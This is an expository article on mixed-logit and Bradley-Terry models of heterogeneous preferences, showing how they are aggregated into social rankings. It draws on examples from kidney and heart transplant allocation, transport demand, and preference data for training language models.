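# Mixed-logit models of differing preferences and their aggregation into one social ranking

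## Random choice, individual differences and what a social ranking is

A mixed logit is a statistical model of how a population chooses. It assumes that each person weighs the features of the options in their own way, and that each person's answers also contain some randomness. Economists developed it to forecast demand for things like cars and train journeys. It can also help turn many people's comparisons of options into a social ranking, which is a single ordering offered as the ranking of the whole population. This requires both describing people's preferences and combining them, and even a good description does not determine how to combine them.

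In organ allocation, for example, somebody has to decide which patients come first. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). The US system for lungs already ranks patients by a weighted score of their attributes. One way to set such weights is to ask the public, as Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A first group of 100 people proposed characteristics that ought to count, and named age, health behaviour and general health most often. A second group of 289 people chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major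 health problem. Each respondent judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles. Respondents nearly agreed about the extreme profiles, choosing the young, healthy, light-drinking patient in 94.0% of comparisons and the opposite profile in 6.4%, but they disagreed a good deal on other pairs.

### From utility to a choice probability

Utility is a number that measures how strongly a person favours an option. The models here compute it as a weighted sum of the option's features, and person i's weights form the coefficient vector βᵢ. Suppose the features are the life-years a patient would gain from a transplant and the years the patient has waited. Patient A would gain 25 years and has waited 1, while patient B would gain 15 and has waited 5. A respondent who gives a weight of 0.14 to each life-year and 0.1 to each year of waiting has a utility of 3.6 for A and 2.6 for B.

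The weighted sum is a simplification because it can't represent a respondent for whom waiting time matters only above some threshold, unless the analyst adds a feature for that. Zilberstein and colleagues give two reasons to accept this simplification. First, they prove that if the only assumption about people's utilities is that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the best option can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features. Second, when they gave language models the respondents' own written explanations, none of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the weighted sum.

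If utility alone determined choices, this respondent would choose A every time, but real respondents are less consistent. Random utility models allow for this by adding a noise term to each option's utility, drawn afresh for every question, and assuming that the person picks the option with the higher total. The logit is the random utility model in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

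The choice probability follows in a few lines. Write d for the utility gap between A and B, and suppose the noise on A happens to be t. The respondent then picks A if the noise on B falls below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−d)·e^(−t)). It remains to average this over all values of t, using the Gumbel density e^(−t)·exp(−e^(−t)). Substituting s = e^(−t) turns the average into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) over s from zero to infinity, and so

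P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 1, as in the example, gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both utilities changes nothing. Doubling every coefficient leaves the person's ranking the same but makes their answers more consistent. The overall size of the coefficients, relative to the randomness in the person's choices, is called scale.

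This is also the Bradley-Terry model, which usually gives each option a positive score p, so that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Setting each score to e raised to the option's utility gives the formula above. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess and report that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They also report a rationale for the Gumbel noise. If a person's impression of an option is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards a Gumbel for most common kinds of stimulus. If the impression is the average of those stimuli, its distribution tends towards a normal, which leads to a rival model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two models usually fit data about equally well.

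Fitting the model means finding the scores that best reproduce the observed choices, though the match is rarely exact. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which 63 of 100 people pick a over b, 72 pick a over c and 58 pick b over c. The best-fitting scores for a, b and c are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64%, 71% and 59%. Only the ratios of the scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to fit three percentages.

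### Wavering and disagreement

The kidney patients included a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who had one a month, both otherwise healthy. Freedman and colleagues fitted scores to all the answers together and got 0.103 for the younger patient and 0.070 for the older one. Under their model, a randomly drawn respondent therefore has a 60% chance of picking the younger patient. This is an estimate of the pooled win probability, which is the probability that a randomly drawn person, answering once, chooses the first option over the second.

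Two very different populations could produce that 60%. In one, all respondents have the same utilities, with a gap of about 0.4 in favour of the younger patient, and each of them wavers. In the other, 60% of respondents would always choose the younger patient and 40% would always choose the older. We can't distinguish these populations from one answer per person. If everyone answered the same question again, people in the first population would repeat their choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people in the second would always repeat it.

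The distinction matters for a social ranking because it affects how many people the ranking overrules. The younger patient is the latent majority in both populations, meaning the option to which more than half of the people give higher utility once the noise is set aside. In the wavering population, everybody favours the younger patient on balance, so ranking that patient first overrules no one. In the divided population, the same ranking overrules two people in five.

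In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about who should get a kidney up to twenty times over two weeks. One question compared a patient who would gain 25 years of life with one who would gain 20 but had waited longer and would be able to work more. The answers from the 52 respondents they analysed split 63 to 37. On average, respondents gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time. If everyone had had the same 63% chance of choosing the more popular patient, that figure would have been roughly 65%. So most of the split on that pair came from differences between people, though some of it was noise in individual people's answers.

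*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with more than 400 respondents, found that people changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when their own estimated utilities for the two patients were close. A logit model predicts more changes in close cases, since a small utility gap means a choice probability near one half, though Keswani and colleagues take them as evidence that the instability is not mere random noise. They also found that models fitted to one person's separate sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, which is harder to explain this way. Some people's weights may change over time, which a model with one fixed coefficient vector per person cannot represent.

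A single logit, fitted to everybody's answers as if they shared one coefficient vector, has to treat all disagreement as random wavering. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, objected to the earlier kidney study on this ground. An algorithm that uses that study's scores will always favour a 30-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker, all else equal, although some respondents chose the other way. Freedman refitted the same answers with a mixed logit, which keeps the noise but also lets the coefficient vector vary across people according to a probability distribution, called the mixing distribution.

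### Three ways to rank options for a group

Even if the analyst knew everybody's utilities exactly, a social ranking would still need a rule for combining them, and reasonable rules disagree. The example below adds a patient C, who would gain only 5 years but has waited 8, and divides ten respondents into groups.

| Respondents | Weight per life-year | Weight per year waited | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
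|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.14 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| One | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Average of the ten | 0.114 | 0.45 | 3.30 | 3.96 | 4.17 |

*Average utility* ranks options by their mean utility across the population. Because utility is a weighted sum, this is the same as scoring the options with the population-average preference vector, which is the mean of everyone's coefficient vectors. The resulting order is C, B, A.

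*Pairwise majority* compares the options two at a time, and the one more people prefer wins. A beats both B and C by six to four, and B beats C by nine to one. The order is A, B, C, the exact reverse.

The *Borda score* of an option is its average rate of winning against the other options. Without noise, A wins 60% of the time against each rival, so it scores 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 90% against C, so it scores 65%. C scores 25%, which makes the order B, A, C. The percentages that Freedman and colleagues report for their eight profiles, such as 94.0%, are in effect Borda scores computed from real answers, which are noisy.

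None of these results is a mistake. Average utility counts how strongly people feel, so in the example one respondent who cares only about waiting time outweighs the other nine. That is right only if the respondent's large coefficients measure strength of feeling. In a fitted logit, they measure it only relative to the noise in the person's choices, so a respondent who answers very consistently gets large coefficients whether or not the matter is important to them. One remedy is to rescale each person's weights to sum to one, as Zilberstein and colleagues do with the utilities they elicit. In the example, this moves A from last place to first, but the outcome would depend on whether waiting is measured in years or months.

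The Borda score has a different weakness, in that noise can change the ranking it produces. If the ten respondents answer with Gumbel noise, the share choosing B over C falls from 90% to 61%, because the six respondents in the largest group sometimes choose C despite preferring B, and the next three are almost indifferent between the two. The Borda scores become 63% for A, 52% for B and 36% for C, so A overtakes B even though nobody's preferences have changed.

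Pairwise majority does not depend on strength of feeling, or on noise if one can recover the latent majorities. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option by majority in pairwise comparison. But a population may have no Condorcet winner. If one third ranks three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no ordering of the options agrees with all three majorities. A single logit cannot reveal such a cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model gives each option one score, so the probabilities it produces always follow a consistent order, whatever the data.

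Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ordering each pair of options solely by how people rank those two, and not making one person a dictator. Pairwise majority is consistent with this theorem because it sometimes fails to produce a ranking, and the Borda score is consistent with it because third options can affect the order of a pair. The theorem doesn't cover average utility, which uses more than rankings because it compares the strength of different people's preferences.

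### Where the mixed logit came from

The idea that differing tastes should show up as choice probabilities is older than the mixed logit. In an account for Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden dates his own version to the mid-1960s and credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce, who had worked on choice in psychology. McFadden's team tested the approach on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Official forecasts predicted that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The team used logit models of individual travellers to forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden concedes that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. For example, it overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

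Those first models gave everyone the same coefficients. Train (2012), in *Mixed Logit*, traces the version with varying coefficients to two 1980 studies of car demand, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Both used market shares, which kept the computation manageable. Averaging the logit formula over a distribution of tastes was difficult at the time, and market-level data required it only once, while data on individual buyers would have required it for each buyer. Faster computers and simulation methods later made individual-level data practical to use. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mixing distribution exists but gives no practical guidance on which one to choose.

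The same problem has since come up in training language models. A common method is to show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function that scores any response. Fang and colleagues describe the standard version, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula with one reward function shared by all raters. This is a single logit, so it treats two raters who want different things as one rater who cannot decide. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the mixed logit to this kind of training, borrowing from econometrics the assumption that the coefficients vary from person to person.

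## Writing down the model: which preferences vary, and how

A mixed logit takes the logit formula for one person and averages it over the population. If a person with coefficient vector β picks one option from a set C, the logit probability of option j is

L(j; C, β) = exp(β·xⱼ) / Σₗ exp(β·xₗ).

Here xⱼ lists the features of option j, β·xⱼ is the weighted sum that gives its utility, and the sum in the denominator runs over every option l in C. With two options the formula reduces to the 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) derived earlier. The mixed-logit probability is

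P(j; C) = ∫ L(j; C, β) f(β | θ) dβ.

The mixing distribution f gives the density of people at each coefficient vector, and θ contains its parameters, such as means and variances. If the population consists of a few types, the integral becomes a sum of the types' logit probabilities, each weighted by the type's share of the population.

Suppose 60% of respondents care only about life-years, with a weight of 0.2 per year, and 40% care only about waiting time, with a weight of 0.5 per year. As before, patient A would gain 25 life-years and has waited 1 year, while patient B would gain 15 life-years and has waited 5 years. The life-years group has utilities of 5 for A and 3 for B, while the waiting-time group has utilities of 0.5 and 2.5. The utilities differ by 2 in both groups but in opposite directions, so the first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second picks A 11.9% of the time.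 The pooled win probability of A is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576.

When each person answers several questions, the analyst has to multiply the probabilities of that person's choices before averaging over people. McFadden and Train write the probability of a sequence of choices as the integral of a product of logit probabilities, one for each choice. In the example, a random respondent who answers twice picks A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.881² + 0.4 × 0.119² = 0.47. Two different respondents both pick A with probability 0.576² = 0.33. The first probability is higher because respondents' preferences differ, and this effect can be seen in panel data, where several answers come from the same respondent.

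### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In a single logit, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the utilities of A and B, not on the other options available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The manual for the statistics package Stata notes that the fitted probabilities will have this property even if real choices do not.

In a mixed logit, adding an option can change the odds between two others. If we add a patient D to the example, with the same life-years and waiting time as A, respondents choose A 32% of the time, D 32% and B 35%. The odds of A against B fall from 1.36 to 0.92, because D draws its support mostly from the life-years group, who would otherwise have picked A. A single logit that matched A's original 57.6% share would keep the odds at 1.36 and predict that B's share falls from 42% to 27%. In the mixed logit, the odds stay constant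 within each of the two groups and change only in the population as a whole.

The property constrains what a single logit can fit even in a survey of pairwise comparisons, which never shows three options at once, because the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Patient C, as before, has 5 life-years to gain and 8 years of waiting. The two-type population picks B over C 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.51 to 1. A single logit that fits both this and the 57.6% for A over B must give A odds of 1.36 × 1.51 = 2.05 to 1 over C, or 67%, but the population actually picks A over C 60% of the time.

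### Which coefficients vary, and in what shape

Analysts who hold a coefficient fixed assume that everyone gives that feature the same weight. They often do this with price because it makes other quantities easier to compute. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, considers it a poor assumption because people's sensitivity to cost usually varies a good deal.

Coefficients that vary are usually given a normal distribution. This puts some people on each side of zero, so it always implies some disagreement about whether a feature is good or bad. *Mixed Logit Models*, a set of course slides, estimates how much electricity customers value having a local supplier, with a mean of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 1.75. A normal distribution with these values puts 10% of customers below zero, and the slides report that 10% dislike a local supplier. But the normal distribution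 would have produced such a group whatever the data were, and the estimates determine only its size. For price, the implied disagreement is plainly false. *Exercise 3*, a mixed-logit exercise from another course, notes that a normal price coefficient means some customers like paying more, and suggests holding the coefficient fixed across customers if that share is large.

A lognormal coefficient is e raised to a normally distributed number, so it is always positive. People can then differ in how much a feature matters to them, but not in whether they like or dislike it. For a feature that everyone dislikes, the analyst reverses the feature's sign. The same slides use a lognormal coefficient for electricity rates that change with the time of day. In their estimates, the middle 95% of customers have coefficients between about 3.8 and 18.8, a fivefold range in strength. A lognormal coefficient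 would have been wrong for drinking in the kidney survey, because some respondents preferred the heavy drinker to an otherwise identical light drinker. The model would have had to treat all of those answers as noise, a mistake that a single logit makes for every feature. The lognormal also has a long right tail, so a few people with very large coefficients can pull the population average well above the typical person's coefficient.

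Hensher and Greene (2002), in *The Mixed Logit Model*, also write out coefficients with uniform and triangular distributions, which have limits at both ends and so rule out extreme preferences.

The analyst must also decide whether the coefficients vary independently. Suppose the weight per life-year is normal with mean 0.12 and standard deviation 0.05, and the weight per year waited is normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Patient A would gain ten more life-years than B and has waited four years less, so the average utility gap is 0.4 in A's favour. If the two weights are independent, 73% of people favour A. If their correlation is 0.8, the figure rises to 91%, because people who give A more credit for life-years also tend to give B more credit for waiting, and the two differences partly cancel. If the correlation is −0.8, the figure falls to 68%. The number of people a ranking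 would overrule therefore depends on the correlation as well as on the means and standard deviations.

Independence is nonetheless a common assumption, partly because it requires fewer parameters. With ten features, independent normals have 20 parameters and fully correlated normals have 65. Stata's *cmmixlogit* command, which fits these models, uses correlated normals only if the user requests them.

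A normal distribution has a single peak at its mean, so it fits poorly when half the population thinks younger patients should come first, the other half thinks the opposite, and hardly anyone holds the average view. It also cannot produce a Condorcet cycle, whatever its parameters. A latent class model can easily represent a divided population. In this model, people of the same type agree completely apart from noise, and the types can differ in any way. McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which a few classes captured quite complex patterns of taste. If complete agreement within a type seems too strong an assumption, the analyst can give each type its own normal distribution, but this adds many more parameters.

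Observed traits of the respondents can explain part of the disagreement. A trait such as age has to act on the coefficients, because adding it directly to utility would add the same amount to every option and cancel out. Hensher and Greene let the mean coefficient on travel time depend on trip length, with random variation around that mean. In a latent class model, the traits can instead shift the probability of belonging to each type. The first approach shifts the whole distribution for each group and, unless the analyst adds more terms, assumes that people disagree equally within every group. Either approach helps correct for an unrepresentative sample. If older respondents are overrepresented and age shifts the coefficients, the analyst can recompute the mixing distribution with the correct age proportions.

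### Scale and normalisation

A person's utility for an option is β·x + σε, where ε is standard Gumbel noise and σ is the size of that noise for that person. Dividing everything by σ does not change which option has the highest utility, so we can estimate only the ratio β/σ from choices. The usual normalisation sets σ to 1 for everybody. A respondent with fitted weights of 0.28 and 0.2 may then care twice as much as one with 0.14 and 0.1, or may care equally and answer with half the noise, and collecting more choices between patients cannot show which is true.

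In a mixed logit, differences in consistency show up as coefficients that rise and fall together. The model therefore needs correlated coefficients to represent a population whose members have the same tastes but differ in how carefully they answer. However, the estimates won't show whether the correlation came from tastes or from noise.

Hess gives an example from transport in which this changes the interpretation. In one model, richer travellers mind cost less. In another, they mind cost as much as poorer travellers do, but mind travel time and changes of train more. The two models can imply the same willingness to pay for every traveller, since one utility function is the other multiplied by a factor that depends on income. The data can distinguish the models only if we assume that rich and poor travellers answer with equal noise. The choice between them affects a ranking by average utility,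 because richer people's preferences would count for less under the first model and for more under the second.

An alternative normalisation expresses utility in units of one feature. When that feature is cost, economists call this willingness-to-pay space. Any feature will serve, so for the kidney patients one could write

utility = b × (life-years + w × years waited),

where w is the number of life-years that a person treats as equal to one year of waiting. Someone with weights of 0.14 and 0.1 has w = 0.71, and someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 has w = 3. The attraction is that w does not depend on scale, since it is a ratio of two coefficients.

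Hess argues that willingness-to-pay space and the ordinary form, preference space, are two ways of writing the same model. Applied studies often treat them as competing models and report that one fits better, but Hess attributes the differences in fit to the distributions the analyst chooses. If the coefficients don't vary, the two forms give identical likelihoods, estimates and standard errors. A latent class model is also the same in both, unless some type gives no weight to the feature that serves as the unit. A respondent who cares only about waiting time, for instance, has no finite w. The two forms are also equivalent with lognormal coefficients, provided the analyst estimates all of their correlations.

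When the coefficients are independent, preference space and willingness-to-pay space give different models. Independence in preference space implies that people who are more sensitive to cost would pay less to save an hour, while independence in willingness-to-pay space implies that they are also more sensitive to time. Hess concludes that neither form is a neutral default.

### What a mixed logit can approximate

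McFadden and Train's approximation theorem is the usual argument for the model's flexibility. It applies to people who choose the option with the highest utility, where utility is a bounded, continuous function of the option's observed features, the person's observed traits and some unobserved influences. Features and traits must lie in closed, bounded ranges. Choice sets must have a maximum size and contain distinct options, and ties must have probability zero. Under these conditions, for any tolerance, a single mixed logit has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones for every choice set and every kind of person.

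The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial whose coefficients vary across people, then adds Gumbel noise too small to matter. The x in the mixed-logit formula therefore includes squares, products and higher powers of the original features, as many as the approximation requires. Most applied models use only the original features, so the theorem does not cover them.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a mixed logit over a fixed list of options to come arbitrarily close to every possible population of rankings, in choices from every subset of the list. The options' feature vectors must be affinely independent, meaning that no option's features are a weighted average of the other options' features, where the weights sum to one and may be negative. With J options and K features,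 the condition fails whenever K is less than J − 1, and otherwise it nearly always holds.

For example, the three kidney patients have features (25, 1), (15, 5) and (5, 8), which are affinely independent, so weighted sums can produce all six rankings. If C had waited nine years instead of eight, B would be halfway between A and C on both features. Every weighted sum would then put B's utility halfway between theirs, so nobody could rank B first or last.

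Economists often add a constant for each option, the same for everybody, to stand for features they did not record, but this doesn't solve the problem. A constant in B's favour allows some people to rank B first, but then nobody can rank it last, so the model still can't represent a population in which half the people put B first and the other half put it last. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that if a weighted sum cannot produce some ranking, no mixed logit with shared constants can closely approximate a population divided between that ranking and its reverse.

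The 2026 version of *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* uses the example of four DVDs described by price and number of helpful reviews. With two features, one fewer than needed to allow every ranking, 12 of the 24 rankings are impossible. If a shop stops selling the second DVD, a mixed logit that uses only these two features, without shared constants, can predict that at most 11% of customers switch to the fourth, although the share in a real population could be anything. Adding the squares and the product of the two features raises the number of features, K, to five and eliminates the approximation errors.

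How much this matters depends on whether anyone holds the excluded rankings. The kidney survey had eight patient profiles that differed in three features, and a weighted sum of three features can produce only 96 of the 40,320 possible orderings. Most of the others would be strange opinions, but some would not, such as the view that drinking should count against young patients but not old ones. Adding every product of the features to the model brings the number of features to seven, exactly what the condition requires for eight options. For a waiting list of thousands, no practical set of features would be enough, so the analyst has to assume that people judge patients roughly by the features in the model. The heart-transplant study offers some support for that assumption, since language models with more information did not beat the weighted sum.

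### When the data can reveal the types

Even if a latent class model describes a population exactly, a different one may fit the same data equally well. Suppose half the population has coefficient vector β and the other half has −β. If one half picks the first option in a pair with probability p, the other half picks it with probability 1 − p, so the pooled win probability is 50% for every pair, whatever β is. If each person answers only once, it is impossible to tell from the data what the two halves disagree about, or whether they disagree at all.

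*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with three options, A, B and C. In one population, half the people rate A and B equally and above C, and the other half rate them equally and below C. In the other population, half the people rank A first, C second and B last, and the rest rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, although the first is divided over C and the second over A and B.

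Zhang and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare when there are two types and at least five options. Five is the threshold because with fewer options the model has more unknowns than the data have probabilities. If each type has its own Bradley-Terry scores for n options, the model has 2(n − 1) free scores plus the share of the first type, or 2n − 1 unknowns. The data supply one probability for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in all. Four options therefore give six probabilities for seven unknowns, and five give ten for nine. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so they turned the problem into a system of polynomial equations, checked one numerical case by computer algebra, and proved that the result carries over to all parameter values except a set of zero volume.

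This property is called generic identifiability, and Fang and colleagues distinguish it from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not strictly identifiable, and the evenly split populations are a counterexample. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the pooled probabilities exactly. With real samples, populations close to one of the exceptions would be very hard to tell apart.

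Less is known about pairwise data with three or more types. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, trained a small language model to sort answers in artificial data into types. With pairwise comparisons and three or four types, the model did no better than guessing, but it found the types when given longer rankings. The pairwise test is harsher than it looks, because a single comparison has only two possible outcomes and so gives little information about which of four types a person belongs to, even to an analyst who knows all the types exactly.

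Full rankings carry more information. The standard model for them is Plackett-Luce, in which a person picks a favourite with logit probabilities, then picks again from the remaining options, and so on down the list. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that if everyone ranks all n options, strict identifiability fails once the number of types reaches (n + 1)/2. Generic identifiability holds for many more types, up to 24 with ten options, according to the formula that Fang and colleagues quote from the same work.

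Partial rankings can also be enough. Zhao and Xia (2019) show in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that ordered top-three lists suffice when there are two types and at least four options. A combination of top-two lists and pairwise comparisons also works.

Several comparisons from the same person can substitute for a ranking. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, describe two populations that choose among options a, b, c and d. In the first, half the people rank them a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In the second, half rank them b, a, c, d and half rank them a, b, d, c. Pooled comparisons of two or even three options are identical in the two populations. But people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population and d to c in the second, so one person's answers to those two comparisons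 are enough to tell the populations apart.

Oh and Shah use this kind of information to recover the types. Their method works when there are few types relative to the number of options, the types' patterns of answers differ enough, and the comparisons connect all the options. The number of people they need grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) sort the respondents themselves into types, using each option's wins minus losses in each person's answers. When there are about as many options as people and the types are equally common, the number of answers they need from each person grows roughly with the square of the number of types.

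## Choosing what to ask, and how many answers each person must give

### Pairs, rankings and ratings

A survey can ask people to choose between two options, rank several, or rate each one separately. Choosing between two is the simplest task, but a full ranking of four options has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers.

Larger choice sets can also reveal disagreement that pooled pairwise choices don't show. Every pair splits evenly when the two halves of a population have opposite coefficients. If these are 2 and −2 on a single feature, and people pick a favourite from three options with values of 1, 0 and −1, only 12% pick the middle one, compared with 33% in an indifferent population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend ternary or otherwise richer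 feedback when a language model learns from groups with different preferences.

Analysts sometimes break a ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate answer. In the Plackett-Luce model, each pair has the correct logit probability, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Three independent pairwise answers about three equally good options would form a cycle a quarter of the time, whereas pairs taken from a ranking never do. Treating the pairs as independent therefore overstates how much information the survey provides.

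The usual model for ratings is the ordered logit. Person i has a reaction to option j equal to βᵢ·xⱼ plus noise, which follows a logistic distribution. The person's thresholds κᵢ₁ < κᵢ₂ < … divide the range of possible reactions into the categories of the scale, and

P(person i rates j at k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(κᵢₖ − βᵢ·xⱼ))).

Both the coefficients and the thresholds can vary across people. The analyst can keep each person's thresholds in order by giving the lowest one a normal distribution and the gaps between neighbouring thresholds lognormal distributions. Utility has no constant term in this model, because adding the same number to every utility and every threshold leaves the probability of each answer unchanged.

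Personal thresholds matter because people use scales differently. Two people might both have utilities of 3.6, 2.6 and 1.5 for patients A, B and C. On a five-point scale, one has thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the other, who is stricter, has thresholds one unit higher. The lenient rater gives B a four or a five 52% of the time and the strict rater 29% of the time, although they agree about the patients. Other people avoid the ends of the scale, which the model represents by placing their outer thresholds far apart.

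Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, fitted a simpler version. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five language-model responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. Their ordered model has a random intercept for each participant, which shifts all of that person's thresholds together but cannot spread them out, and everyone has the same coefficients. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Men may have seen less toxicity in the same responses, or they may have needed to see more before agreeing that a response was toxic, and the model treats these two possibilities identically.

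Turning ratings into pairs removes the thresholds, since a person who rates A above B does so whether they are strict or lenient. This works only if both ratings come from the same person. But a pair does not show whether the person thought both options were good or both were bad, and equal ratings produce no pair. If the analyst drops the ties, people whose thresholds happen to separate the two options count for more.

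The largest loss is information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 70% of people rate the first of two options one point above the second, and 30% rate it three points below. The first option's average rating is 0.2 points lower, yet it wins 70% of the pairwise comparisons. The average rating is the better guide to average utility only if a point represents roughly the same difference in utility for everyone.

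Ali and colleagues tested a cruder conversion, turning five-point toxicity ratings into agree or disagree and discarding the neutral ones. Language models trained on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than models trained on the binary version. However, the binary version also contained fewer ratings, and a less toxic model does not necessarily reflect its raters' preferences more accurately.

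### Why one answer per person can be too little

Noisy pairwise choices similarly lose information about strength of preference. Suppose 70% of people have a utility gap of +1 for the first option and 30% have a gap of −3. The larger group picks the first option 73.1% of the time, and the smaller group picks it 4.7% of the time. The pooled win probability is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526, but the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The first option wins most comparisons despite its lower average utility, because choice probabilities change less and less as gaps grow. Someone with a gap of −1 already picks the second option 73% of the time, so a larger gap can add at most 27 percentage points.

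A uniform population, where everyone has a gap of +0.104, gives the same 0.526. With one answer per person, the analyst cannot distinguish this population from the 70/30 one, just as they cannot distinguish wavering kidney respondents from divided ones. Here, confusing the two can reverse the ranking, because average utility favours the second option in the 70/30 population and the first in the uniform one.

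A second answer from each person distinguishes the 70/30 population from the uniform one. The probability that a person favours the first option twice is 0.7 × 0.731² + 0.3 × 0.047² = 0.375 in the 70/30 population and 0.526² = 0.277 in the uniform population.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a version of this that does not depend on the logit formula. One anonymous forced answer per person reveals only the average direction of preference. Repeated answers also reveal how much of the disagreement is lasting, through the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. These rates are 50% and 30% in the 70/30 population, and both are 50% in the uniform population.

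Two answers from each person still do not determine which option has the higher average utility. If half of the population has a utility gap of about +1.65 and the other half about −1.31, the probability of picking the first option is again 0.526 for one answer and 0.375 for both of two answers, but the average gap is +0.17. Three answers would distinguish this population from the 70/30 one, because the probability that a person picks the first option all three times is 0.300 in this population and 0.274 in the 70/30 one. More generally, if p is a person's probability of picking the first option, d answers from each person reveal the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the d-th power, and nothing else about how p varies.

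### How many repetitions are enough

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied this problem for rankings of language models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang had shown that one comparison per user can be insufficient. In Aiyer and Shao's setting, a user with a particular task compares the same two models d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, the answers follow a logit with known noise, and a user's opinion of one model implies nothing about their opinion of another. The aim is to rank the models by average utility. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

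Aiyer and Shao prove that the obvious method, averaging maximum-likelihood estimates of each user's utility gap, can require a number of repetitions proportional to 1/Δ². The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes a user's answers most probable. The method needs this many repetitions because the estimates can be biased. If a user's true gap is 1, the largest value allowed, chance can push the estimate below 1 but not above it. The resulting error is of order 1/√d for each such user, and recruiting more users does not average it away because it always has the same sign.

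A better method uses the fact that a utility gap can be written as an infinite series. With q = 1 − p and the noise at its standard level,

gap = ln(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

If a user picks the first option W times out of d, one can estimate the gap as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. On average, this estimate equals the sum of the first d terms of the series. The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/Δ). Halving Δ then adds a fixed number of answers per user, whereas with the obvious method it could quadruple the number. A second fix, which recalibrates the maximum likelihood estimates before averaging them, has the same logarithmic growth.

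Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth. For any d, they construct two populations that have the same averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, but whose average utilities favour different options. No method can distinguish these populations from d repeated answers per person. The average gaps in these constructions shrink exponentially with d, which is why a logarithmic number of answers is both necessary and sufficient.

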